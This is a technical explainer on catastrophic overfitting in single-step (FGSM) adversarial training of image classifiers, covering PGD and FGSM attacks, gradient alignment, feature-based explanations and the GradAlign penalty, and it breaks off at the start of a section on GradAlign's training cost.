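# Smoothing the loss surface and constraining weight updates to prevent catastrophic overfitting

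## What is catastrophic overfitting?

Catastrophic overfitting is a failure of adversarial training, the standard method for making an image classifier resist small input changes designed to fool it. It mostly affects variants that save computation by computing each change in a single step. The classifier becomes more robust for a number of epochs (passes through the training images). Then, often within one epoch, it loses all its resistance to stronger attacks, while its resistance to the attack used in training stays high or rises.

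### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that a neural network misclassifies it, though the change is too slight for a person to notice. In a well-known demonstration from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added an imperceptibly faint pattern to a photograph, which changed the class that the image classifier GoogLeNet assigned to it.

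Studies of such attacks must limit how much the attacker may change an image. Usually, no pixel value may change by more than the perturbation radius ε. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, ε is usually 8/255, which lets each value move up or down by at most eight of the 255 brightness steps. If δ is the change to the whole image, the rule is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest absolute entry of δ. The images that satisfy this rule form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the original. This "ball" is geometrically a cube, and it has 3,072 dimensions for a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel.

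Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the task of training a robust network as a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell(x+\delta,\, y;\, \theta)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, θ is the network's weights, and the loss ℓ grows as the network's answer gets worse. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the most damaging change inside the ball. In the outer minimization, the trainer looks for weights that keep this worst-case loss low on average. A network with a small worst-case loss would be guaranteed to have a small loss for every allowed change.

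The inner problem is NP-hard, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, so nobody can solve it exactly for networks of realistic size. Adversarial training uses an ordinary attack instead, and its result is limited by how good that attack is. For each batch of images, the trainer runs the attack and then updates the weights on the attacked images.

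### One step or ten

The cheapest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced:

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x, y; \theta)\big)$$

The input gradient ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Its sign gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss. FGSM moves every value by the full ε in that direction, which leads to a corner of the cube. If the loss were exactly linear inside the cube, no point in it would have a higher loss than this corner.

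Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps of size α instead:

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d}\Big(\delta^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x+\delta^{t}, y; \theta)\big)\Big)$$

The symbol Π denotes the projection, which clips any entry beyond ±ε back to that limit, and d is the number of pixel values. PGD computes a new gradient at each step, so it can change direction where the loss surface curves. PGD-10 takes ten steps, and PGD-50-10, a common test attack, takes fifty steps from each of ten random starting points.

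FGSM-RS, where RS stands for random start, keeps the single step but begins it at a point η drawn uniformly from the ball:

$$\delta_{\text{FGSM-RS}} = \Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d}\Big(\eta + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\, \ell(x+\eta, y; \theta)\big)\Big)$$

FGSM training takes less compute than PGD training because it computes fewer gradients. Ordinary training computes one gradient per batch, for the weights. FGSM training computes two, one for the pixels and one for the weights, so an epoch takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary one. PGD-10 training computes eleven, and its ten attack steps have to run one after another because each starts where the last one ended.

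Measured times fit this count well. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) reports about 25 seconds per epoch for FGSM-RS training on CIFAR-10 and about 105 seconds for PGD-7. The ratio is 4.1, compared with the 4 expected from the number of gradients (eight for PGD-7 and two for FGSM-RS). The FGSM-RS network reached 45% robust accuracy (the share of test images still classified correctly under attack) in about six minutes, while PGD-7 took about seventeen. The original PGD recipe of Mądry and colleagues takes almost 5,000 minutes on the same hardware, but most of that gap comes from a better learning-rate schedule and low-precision arithmetic, which also speed up PGD training.

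### The collapse

Before 2020 most researchers had dismissed FGSM training because the networks it produced had almost no accuracy against PGD. Wong and colleagues found that adding the random start was enough to fix this. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, plain FGSM training ended with 0.00% accuracy under PGD-50-10. The random start raised accuracy to 44.01%, and lengthening the step to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%. With a step of 16/255, accuracy fell back to 0.00%.

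Wong, Rice and Kolter looked at the learning curves of the failed runs and saw that the networks had first gained a reasonable amount of robustness, then lost it over a couple of epochs. They named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded a particularly clear case when they trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8/255. Around epoch 23, test accuracy against PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while test accuracy against FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Until then, FGSM's single step had approximated PGD's multiple steps well, and the average loss from PGD had never exceeded the loss from FGSM by more than 5%.

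Networks that Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained in this way scored about 85% on unaltered images, so the 86.7% accuracy against FGSM means that the attack had essentially no effect after the collapse. The PGD result shows that adversarial examples still existed for practically every test image, but FGSM no longer found them.

The timing varies a good deal between runs. In *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2021), the collapse came at epoch 13 with the same type of network and the same radius. In a 200-epoch FGSM-RS run in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Single-step Adversarial Training* (Kim, Lee and Lee, 2021), robustness broke down around epoch 22, came back around epoch 45, and vanished for good soon after epoch 70.

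That run also shows that catastrophic overfitting can still occur with a random start, which mainly raises the radius at which it begins. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to ε = 6/255, while FGSM-RS worked up to 9/255 and fell to 0% robust accuracy at 10/255. Even two steps can be too few. At 16/255, PGD-2 training averaged 9.92% robust accuracy over five runs, with a standard deviation of 14 points because some runs collapsed and others did not.

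Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli define catastrophic overfitting using a training attack A, which need not be FGSM, and a stronger test attack B. It occurs when accuracy against A suddenly rises and accuracy against B suddenly falls, on both training and test images. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) describes fast adversarial training as still susceptible to it.

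### Robust overfitting is a different failure

Catastrophic overfitting is easily confused with robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) described in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with a ten-step PGD attack for 200 epochs. Robust accuracy on the test set peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, then fell slowly to 48.6% by the end of training. The network stayed fairly robust throughout this decline.

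The two failures also differ in what the network overfits. In robust overfitting, it overfits the training images, so the loss under the same attack keeps falling on the training set while rising on the test set. In catastrophic overfitting, it overfits the training attack, so the loss is high under a stronger attack even on the training images.

Either can occur without the other. Rice and colleagues reduced the step size in their FGSM-RS training to 7/255, which avoided the collapse, but test robust accuracy still drifted down from 46.3% to 40.2%.

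### Why weak attacks miss it

Someone who monitored the run above with FGSM alone would have seen accuracy under attack double at epoch 23 and could have mistaken the collapse for an improvement. Kim and colleagues found that a collapsed network can classify the point at the end of the full FGSM step correctly but misclassify points partway along the same line. FGSM skips these points because it takes a single full step, while PGD takes smaller steps and can land on them.

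Catastrophic overfitting is a case of gradient masking, where a defence appears robust because its gradients fail to lead the attack to adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) treats masking as an incomplete defence, since the adversarial examples still exist and an attacker can search for them another way. The masking in a collapsed network is fairly weak, because PGD still finds them. Other defences have masked their gradients well enough to defeat PGD too, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) counts masking among the most common reasons why a defence looks effective at first and is later broken. A good PGD score is therefore not conclusive evidence that a remedy for catastrophic overfitting works, because the remedy might only have masked the gradients more thoroughly.

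The usual safeguard is AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) assembled in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in their loss functions. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search without gradients. An image counts as robust only if it withstands all four. The settings are fixed in advance, so poor tuning can't weaken the test.

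Andriushchenko and Flammarion ran AutoAttack on their FGSM-RS networks at ε = 8/255, where no collapse had occurred. Robust accuracy was 45.10% under PGD-50-10 and 42.80% under AutoAttack. Even sound defences typically lose two or three points, so gradient masking accounts for little, if any, of these networks' robustness.

### Early stopping

Because a modest PGD attack reveals the collapse immediately, Wong and colleagues proposed using one to decide when to stop training. At the end of each epoch, the trainer runs a five-step PGD attack on a single batch of training images. If accuracy has suddenly dropped, the trainer stops and keeps the weights from before the drop. The check takes little compute and recovers some robustness. It raised robust accuracy from 0.00% to 38.86% for plain FGSM training, and from 0.00% to 40.38% for FGSM-RS with the overlong step of 16/255.

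But the rescued networks classified only about 71% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 85.32% for the FGSM-RS network that trained to the end without collapsing. Kang and Moosavi-Dezfooli attribute the shortfall to insufficient training, which seems right, since training ends whenever the collapse occurs. On ImageNet, a much larger benchmark of photographs, Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw FGSM-RS training at ε = 6/255 collapse after about three epochs, and stopping there would leave a barely trained network.

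Robustness also suffers at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, FGSM-RS with early stopping reached 22.24% robust accuracy, while PGD-10 training reached 30.65%. Early stopping limits the damage from a collapse, but training cannot continue past it.

### Two loss surfaces

A remedy that lets training continue has to change something about the loss, and the literature uses "loss surface" for two different things. The loss ℓ(x + δ, y; θ) depends on both the image and the weights. The input-space loss surface shows how the loss varies with δ over the ℓ∞ ball when the weights are fixed, and an attack climbs it. Training descends the weight-space loss surface, which shows how the loss varies with θ when the images are fixed. A ResNet-18 has about eleven million weights. Mądry and colleagues discuss both surfaces within a few lines, comparing the many similar peaks they found inside the ball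 with the many similar valleys that researchers believe exist over the weights.

The two surfaces are distinct but connected, because every weight update also changes the input-space surface around every image. Kim and colleagues plotted this surface around a picture of a dog before and after the network trained on one batch. After the batch, a strip of misclassified points had appeared between the picture and its FGSM example, and the strip grew with further training.

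Most of the remedies covered here either smooth the input-space loss surface or limit how the weights move during training. GradAlign smooths the surface by penalising input gradients that change direction inside the perturbation ball. Methods that limit weight movement include gradient clipping, training in a low-dimensional subspace and resets to averaged weights. ZeroGrad doesn't fit neatly into either group because it changes the attack, setting the smallest entries of the input gradient to zero before the FGSM step, so any effect on how the weights move is indirect. *SORA* (2026) lists other methods that add random noise to the attack or adapt its step size.

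## Why would the shape of the loss surface cause the collapse?

FGSM computes the input gradient at one point and moves every pixel as if that gradient held across the whole ℓ∞ ball. Most explanations of catastrophic overfitting start from this assumption. While the input-space loss surface is nearly linear, FGSM examples are close to the worst in the ball, and training on them makes the network robust. Once the surface bends sharply, FGSM examples can become harmless, and training on them no longer adds robustness. There is good evidence that the surface bends at about the time robustness disappears. It is less clear what makes it bend, or whether a bent surface has to lead to a collapse.

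### When one step is enough

Close to an image x, the loss is approximately

$$\ell(x+\delta) \approx \ell(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

where gᵢ is the i-th entry of the input gradient. The attacker can choose each δᵢ separately, anywhere between −ε and ε. The best choice is ε where gᵢ is positive and −ε where it is negative, which is the FGSM perturbation, and it raises the approximate loss by ε times the sum of the |gᵢ|. If the input gradient is constant throughout the ball, the approximation is exact and FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly. A loss with this property is locally linear.

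Curvature can make FGSM miss the point where the loss is highest, as a made-up example with one pixel shows. Suppose ε = 1 and changing the pixel by δ raises the loss by 2δ − 2δ². The slope at δ = 0 is positive, so FGSM moves to δ = 1, where the loss is the same as at the start. The loss is highest at δ = 0.5, which PGD reaches with a step of 0.5.

Local linearity is sufficient for FGSM to work but not strictly necessary. If every entry of the gradient keeps its sign throughout the ball, the loss keeps rising as each pixel moves towards the corner FGSM picks, so FGSM still finds the maximum however much the slopes vary.

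### Gradient alignment

Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured local linearity by comparing the input gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point nearby. They called the average cosine between the two the gradient alignment:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y),\;\eta\sim\mathcal{U}([-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]^d)}\Big[\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y;\theta),\;\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big)\Big]$$

It equals 1 when the loss is linear inside the ball and is close to 0 when the two gradients are nearly orthogonal.

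In their ResNet-18 run, where robustness vanished around epoch 23, gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 in the same epoch. Two unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions have a cosine near zero, so after the collapse the gradient at the image was almost no help in predicting the gradient a few brightness steps away. The FGSM and PGD perturbations had pointed in much the same direction until then, but the cosine between them dropped at the same time.

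The measure compares directions and ignores lengths. *SORA* gives a formula for a closely related cosine, between the gradient g at a point and the gradient after a small step of size α in a direction v:

$$1-\cos \;\approx\; \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\,\big\|h_{\perp g}\big\|^2, \qquad h=\frac{Hv}{\|g\|}$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixels, and the subscript keeps only the part of h perpendicular to g. At this order, curvature lowers the cosine only if it changes the gradient's direction, not just its length. The drop in the cosine also grows with the square of the step size, which helps explain why larger radii are harder.

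Gradient alignment is measured at random points, whereas an attack moves in a direction where the surface tends to curve more. *SORA* compared alignment at random and attacked points during FGSM training on CIFAR-10. Before the collapse, alignment was usually higher at the random points. During the collapse the gap closed, which suggests that the surface had become strongly curved in nearly every direction.

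### Why a random start helps

Wong and colleagues suggested that the random start works by adding variety, since plain FGSM trains only on corners of the cube. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD-10 but moving every finished perturbation to a corner. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD-10, so training only on corners did no harm when PGD took several steps to choose each corner.

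They proposed instead that the random start helps because it shortens the perturbation. If FGSM-RS starts at a uniformly random point and takes a step α between 0 and 2ε, their first lemma gives

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\delta_{\text{FGSM-RS}}\|_2 \;\le\; \sqrt{d}\,\sqrt{-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\varepsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}}$$

Here ‖δ‖₂ is the ordinary Euclidean length. Plain FGSM changes all d pixel values by ε, so its perturbation always has length ε√d.

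The recommended step is α = 1.25ε. Take a pixel whose gradient is positive. It starts anywhere between −ε and ε, and the step carries it to somewhere between 0.25ε and 2.25ε. The projection clips everything above ε, which happens with probability 0.625. Otherwise the final value lies uniformly between 0.25ε and ε. The mean squared change is then

$$\varepsilon^2\left(-\frac{1.25^3}{6}+\frac{1.25^2}{2}+\frac{1}{3}\right)\approx 0.789\,\varepsilon^2$$

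Since √0.789 ≈ 0.89, the bound is about 0.89ε√d. At ε = 8/255, this is the length of a perturbation that changes every pixel value by about 7/255. The calculation assumes that the sign of the gradient is independent of the starting point, which is reasonable while the loss is nearly linear.

Shorter perturbations help because the error of a linear approximation grows roughly with ‖δ‖₂². That argument uses second derivatives, which don't exist everywhere in networks built from ReLU units (units that replace negative values with zero), so Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested it by experiment. They started with perturbations that changed every pixel by ε, then set varying fractions of the entries to zero, which reduces ‖δ‖₂ without changing the largest entry. The linear approximation became more accurate as the perturbation got shorter, in both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

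If the length of the perturbation is what matters, plain FGSM with a shorter step should do as well as FGSM-RS. They trained networks for ε = 8/255 using FGSM with a step of 7/255 and no random start. With early stopping, robust accuracy averaged 45.35% over five runs, compared with 45.60% for FGSM-RS and 36.35% for FGSM with the full step. The lemma also fits the failure that Wong and colleagues saw with a step of 16/255. That step equals 2ε, where the bound rises to ε√d and the random start no longer shortens the perturbation.

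But shorter perturbations can't be the whole explanation. N-FGSM, a later variant, draws its noise from a ball twice as wide, takes a step of ε and skips the projection. By the same calculation, its perturbations have a typical length of about 1.53ε√d, 1.7 times that of FGSM-RS, but it avoids the collapse in settings where FGSM-RS fails. *SORA* attributes N-FGSM's success to the greater variety of perturbation sizes, a form of the idea that the corner experiment seemed to rule out. Both results can be true, since single-step training may need variety even if PGD training doesn't.

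ImageNet is another exception. At ε = 6/255, FGSM-RS collapsed early but plain FGSM did not, despite its longer perturbations. Andriushchenko and Flammarion didn't have the resources to repeat the run with other random seeds, so the result may have been chance.

### A collapse caused by one filter

A ResNet-18 has so many parts that it is hard to see which ones bend the loss surface. Andriushchenko and Flammarion looked for the same failure in a much smaller network. It had one convolutional layer with four 3 × 3 filters, followed by ReLU units and one linear layer. They trained it on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 10/255. It collapsed around epoch 6 with the usual signs, including a simultaneous fall in PGD accuracy and gradient alignment.

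One of the four filters had become a variant of the Laplace filter, a standard edge detector that strongly amplifies fine-grained noise. After the collapse, this filter and its outgoing weights grew much larger, unlike the other three. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion set the filter to zero, gradient alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71, close to its value before the collapse.

A simplified network with one filter w and bias b shows how noise sensitivity destroys alignment. The filter looks at k separate patches of the image, and the unit for patch i is on if the filter's response plus b is at least zero. Let aᵢ be 1 if the unit is on for the original image and 0 if it is off, let aᵢ′ be the same for the noisy image, and let uᵢ be the unit's outgoing weight. The alignment between the two gradients is

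$$\cos = \frac{\sum_i u_i^2\,a_i\,a_i'}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2\,a_i\;\sum_i u_i^2\,a_i'}}$$

Only units that are on in both images add to the numerator of the alignment. Most of the Laplace-like filter's responses to the original image were negative, so most of its units were off. Small uniform noise switched nearly half of them on. Suppose 4 of 100 equally weighted units are on before the noise, 50 are on after it, and 2 are on both times. The alignment is then 2/√(4 × 50), or about 0.14. The other filters barely responded to the same noise, so their units did not change.

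This experiment shows that a single filter can ruin local linearity, and that the collapse doesn't require a deep network. It is unknown whether deep networks fail in the same way, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion could not identify particular filters responsible in them.

### Why training starts well

FGSM training works at first, so the network must begin with a fairly linear loss surface. A second lemma from Andriushchenko and Flammarion explains why in a simple case. It concerns a one-layer convolutional network with ReLU units, independent normally distributed weights and zero biases, shown patches z with uniformly random pixel values. As the numbers of patches k and filters m go to infinity,

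the alignment is at least

$$\max\Big\{\tfrac{1}{2},\;\; 1-\sqrt{2\rho}\Big\}, \qquad \rho=\mathbb{E}\big[\exp(-r^2/\varepsilon^2)\big]$$

Here r is a filter's response to a patch, divided by the length of the filter's weight vector, and ρ is an average over random filters and patches.

This proof also depends on units switching on or off. Noise can switch a unit only if it outweighs the filter's response to the patch. When r is large compared with ε, a switch is very unlikely, ρ is tiny, and the bound is close to 1. The floor of 0.5 holds for any ε because the noise is as likely to raise a response as to lower it, so a unit that is on stays on at least half the time.

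Simulations with 27 values per patch, as in the four-filter network, gave alignments between 0.7 and 1 for radii up to 0.1, about three times the usual radius of 8/255.

The lemma doesn't cover trained weights, because training makes the weights depend on one another and on the data. The Laplace-like filter shows how far the alignment can then fall. The proof also doesn't extend to deep networks, although Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured an alignment of 0.85 in an untrained ResNet-18. The lemma explains why FGSM training works early on, but not why it later fails.

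### Distorted decision boundaries

Kim and colleagues measured the bending by counting how many images have misclassified points partway along the FGSM step:

$$d=\frac{|S_D\cap S_N|}{|S_N|}$$

S_N is the set of images classified correctly at both ends of the line, and S_D is the set with at least one misclassified point strictly between the ends. Kim and colleagues called d distortion and estimated it by checking 100 points along the line for each image. A network whose loss is linear along the line should have almost no distortion, because the full step would raise the loss the most.

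In the 200-epoch run, distortion appeared when robustness first collapsed, was absent while robustness recovered, and returned at the final collapse. Networks trained with PGD-2 or with TRADES, another multi-step method, never showed distortion.

Kim and colleagues tracked individual batches during the final collapse. The perturbations that PGD-7 found shrank, as one would expect if the vulnerable points had moved closer to the image. The squared length of the input gradient peaked at about 35 times its earlier level, a sign that the loss surface had become much steeper.

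They blamed the fixed size of the FGSM step. Training lowers the loss at the end of the step but doesn't directly constrain the points before it. This doesn't matter on a linear surface, but once the surface curves, the loss can rise partway along the step without affecting the training loss. To test this, they kept the FGSM direction but trained on the nearest misclassified point they found along it. This prevented the collapse, which supports their claim that the problem lies more in the size of the step than in its direction.

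*SORA* extends this account by testing a collapsed network, trained at a fixed radius, with FGSM steps of many sizes. The network's accuracy dropped sharply for a step of 2/255 but was high for 6/255. For steps in the opposite direction, accuracy was high at 2/255 and dropped sharply at 6/255. *SORA* calls this epsilon overfitting because the network resists perturbations of some sizes but fails on others.

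The loss surface is already distorted before the collapse, though less severely. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) reports that some FGSM examples have a lower loss than the original images, even though the attack is meant to raise it. A few of these abnormal examples appear while the network is still robust.

### Is lost linearity a cause or a symptom?

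FGSM fails on a curved surface, but something else could cause both the curvature and the loss of robustness. If the change in the surface causes the collapse, it must come first, and it did in two sets of measurements. In *SORA*'s FGSM run, gradient alignment started to drop at batch 3775, while FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly diverged only around batch 3825. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, found a longer lead, with the cosine between the training attack and a PGD attack falling from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness dropped. This order doesn't exclude a common cause, and Pan attributes the collapse to a drift of the weights that barely changes the training loss.

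Experiments that control linearity directly provide stronger evidence. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion added GradAlign, a penalty on low gradient alignment, FGSM training no longer collapsed. High alignment therefore seems to be enough to prevent the collapse, at least in the networks they tested.

Sivashankar and Selvam (2022), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, asked whether high linearity is also necessary. They trained a small five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at ε = 16/255 and tested it on 1,000 images with PGD-10. They compared four versions: no penalty, GradAlign, a penalty that pushes the weight matrices towards orthogonality, and both penalties together. The orthogonality penalty applies to the fully connected layers and has the form

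$$\big\|W^{\top}W-I\big\|_F^2$$

where W is a layer's weight matrix, I is the identity matrix, and the Frobenius norm adds up the squares of all the entries. The penalty is zero when the columns of W have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. Earlier work on Parseval networks, which keep their weight matrices close to orthogonal, suggested that this could limit how strongly each layer amplifies a change in its input.

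Both versions with GradAlign kept their linearity and never lost robustness. In the other two versions, linearity fell considerably while robustness kept rising. Robustness later declined, but it recovered even though linearity stayed close to zero. The decline and recovery happened between epochs 20 and 60 in the version without any penalty, and between epochs 10 and 30 in the version with the orthogonality penalty.

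The orthogonality penalty did not prevent the fall in linearity, though orthogonality and linearity tended to move together. GradAlign alone also made the weights more orthogonal than they were without a penalty. Sivashankar and Selvam concluded that high linearity is probably sufficient but not necessary. They compared the decline and recovery to double descent, where test error falls, rises and then falls again.

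Their conclusion is reasonable in principle, since FGSM needs only the signs of the gradient to hold steady, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The network was far smaller than a ResNet-18, and its robustness declined and recovered over tens of epochs, unlike a collapse within one epoch. The test also relied on PGD-10, which follows gradients and may be unreliable when neighbouring gradients differ greatly. Some of the recovered robustness could be gradient masking, and a gradient-free attack would help to check this.

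### Inducing the collapse by changing the data

None of this explains why training would bend the surface. Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, looked for the reason in the images. They argued that you can't separate cause from effect just by observing collapses, so they tried to induce a collapse at radii where FGSM training normally works.

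They gave each class its own faint pattern and added it to every image of that class:

$$\tilde{x}=x+\beta\,v(y)$$

The pattern v(y) depends only on the label y. Its entries are all +1 or −1, so adding it with strength β changes each pixel value by exactly β. Most of the experiments used broad, smooth patterns similar to those in natural images. A classifier can learn such patterns easily, and β determines how well they survive an attack.

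Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks with FGSM on these images at several radii. Training on the original CIFAR-10 images does not collapse at ε = 4/255 or 6/255, but with the added patterns it collapsed at both radii when β was about as large as ε. Much weaker patterns made little difference, while much stronger ones gave high robustness because the attacker could not hide them and the network could rely on them alone.

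They also induced the collapse on four other image datasets, in a larger network, and when they limited the perturbation's Euclidean length instead of its largest pixel change.

To find out what the networks had learned, the researchers tested them on the original images and on images carrying the pattern of the wrong class. They did this in detail for β = 8/255 and ε = 6/255. A network trained without attacks relied almost entirely on the patterns and did no better than chance on the original images. One trained with PGD used both the patterns and the image content. The FGSM-trained network also used both until it collapsed around epoch 8, after which it relied on the patterns alone, much like the network trained without attacks.

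Curvature followed the same course. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues measured it as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian with respect to the pixels, averaged over 100 training images. Curvature rose steeply during the first epochs of both FGSM and PGD training. It then levelled off under PGD, but under FGSM it surged around the time of the collapse and ended up about 100 times higher. PGD training seems to limit curvature because its extra steps find the weaknesses that a curved surface creates.

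In their proposed explanation, the network has to combine the easy patterns with more complicated image content to resist attacks, and this requires a more curved function. The added curvature eventually makes FGSM, the training attack, ineffective. Training then no longer favours the harder content, and the easy patterns are enough for a low training loss.

Their best test of this explanation eliminated the need to combine the two sources. They removed the part of each original image that overlapped with the patterns, so a simple classifier could use the patterns without interference. After this change, none of the combinations of β and ε they tried led to a collapse, and curvature stayed low under both FGSM and PGD.

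Two known remedies, GradAlign and N-FGSM, could still prevent the collapse induced on the altered images, but for some values of β they needed stronger settings, which also lowered curvature. A remedy tuned on ordinary CIFAR-10 may therefore fail on data with shortcuts that are easier to learn.

On ImageNet-100, a hundred-class subset of ImageNet, the induced collapse was harder to detect because even PGD failed to find adversarial examples afterwards. AutoAttack did find them, so a PGD score alone can be misleading.

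Removing information from the images had a less consistent effect. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues filtered the fine detail out of CIFAR-10, FGSM training at ε = 8/255 reached 47.0% robust accuracy, compared with 0.0% on the original images. At 16/255, training on the filtered images still collapsed to 0.0%. Fine detail therefore contributes to the collapse at the smaller radius, but filtering it out doesn't prevent collapse at every radius.

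These experiments show that image content can trigger a collapse, and that the need to combine features raises curvature in the altered data. Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues consider features the likely main trigger in natural datasets too, but the evidence for this is less direct. On ordinary CIFAR-10 at 8/255, they saw the same rise and explosion in curvature but did not identify which natural features were competing. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* offers a related explanation, likening the collapse to a backdoor, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger pattern.

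If their account is right, competition between features makes the loss surface lose its linearity, which in turn makes FGSM ineffective. This would explain why GradAlign can prevent the collapse without removing its underlying cause, and why the penalty must be stronger when that cause is stronger.

### Features shared between classes

Wei, Guo and Wang (2025) found more evidence that networks discard useful features. In *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, they studied features that several classes share, such as the wheels of cars and trucks. Wheels don't distinguish cars from trucks, but they help rule out the other eight classes in CIFAR-10.

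To measure how much a network uses such features, they looked at its last layer. Each class score is a sum of contributions, one from each feature that the earlier layers extract. For every class they averaged these contributions over attacked test images, which gave one vector per class. They then computed the cosine between the vectors for every pair of classes and added up the positive values:

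$$\text{CAS}=\sum_{i\neq j}\max\big(C[i,j],\,0\big)$$

C[i, j] is the cosine for classes i and j, and CAS stands for class attribution similarity. With ten classes, CAS can be at most 90, and a higher value means the classes share more features.

In fast adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CAS and robustness rose together until the best checkpoint. After catastrophic overfitting, CAS had fallen to 2.1 and robust accuracy was near zero. Wei and colleagues concluded that the network had almost completely lost the shared features it had learned earlier, and that losing them is an underlying mechanism of the collapse.

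The first conclusion fits the work of Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues, whose FGSM-trained network also stopped using image content it had previously relied on. The claim about mechanism needs more support. Wei and colleagues compared fast adversarial training at only three points (epoch 10, the best checkpoint and after the collapse), so we can't tell from their results whether the shared features disappeared before robustness did or because robustness was lost.

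Their results for PGD training also suggest that losing shared features does not by itself destroy robustness. At ε = 8/255, CAS fell from 25.6 at the best checkpoint to 9.0 at the end of training, as robust overfitting set in, but robust accuracy fell only from 47.8% to 42.5%.

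## How does GradAlign work, and what did its tests show?

Experiments have not yet shown why training bends the input-space loss surface, but GradAlign penalises the bending directly, whatever its cause. Andriushchenko and Flammarion proposed the method in 2020. It adds a term to the FGSM training loss that grows when the input gradient changes direction inside the ℓ∞ ball. With a strong enough penalty, FGSM training on CIFAR-10 no longer collapsed at any radius they tested, up to 32/255, but it took about three times as long.

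### The penalty

The penalty is one minus the gradient alignment, multiplied by a strength λ. For a single image, the full training loss is

$$\ell(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}},\,y;\,\theta)\;+\;\lambda\Big(1-\cos\big(\nabla_x\ell(x,y;\theta),\;\nabla_x\ell(x+\eta,y;\theta)\big)\Big)$$

where η is a random point drawn uniformly from the ℓ∞ ball. The bracket is 0 when the two gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

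For CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion set λ to 0.2. In their collapsed ResNet-18, where the alignment was 0.05, the penalty would have added 0.19 to the loss. This is fairly small compared with the loss of about 2.3 for a network that gives all ten classes equal probability.

### One training step

For each batch of images, the trainer does the following:

1. Compute the input gradient at every image x, keeping the intermediate results that show how this gradient depends on the weights.
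2. Multiply the sign of the gradient by ε to get the FGSM perturbation, which counts as a constant from here on.
3. Draw a random η for every image and compute a second input gradient at x + η, again keeping the intermediate results.
4. Compute the cosine between the two gradients for each image, average one minus the cosine over the batch, and multiply by λ.
5. Run the network on the FGSM examples, compute the ordinary loss and add the penalty.
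6. Differentiate the sum with respect to the weights and update them.

GradAlign computes the second gradient at a random point, whereas an attack would search for the point where the surface bends most. Andriushchenko and Flammarion chose random points because gradient alignment had closely tracked the cosine between the FGSM and PGD perturbations in all their experiments. A random point therefore gave much the same information as a PGD attack, without the extra steps. Computing the second gradient at the FGSM example also prevented the collapse and gave similar results.

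A NeurIPS reviewer of Andriushchenko and Flammarion's paper asked whether random sampling would still suffice for larger images. A larger image has more directions in which the loss surface could bend, and one random point might miss the important ones. LLR, an earlier penalty with a similar aim, avoids this risk by searching for the point where the loss is least linear, but the search adds gradient steps.

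### Why training takes three times as long

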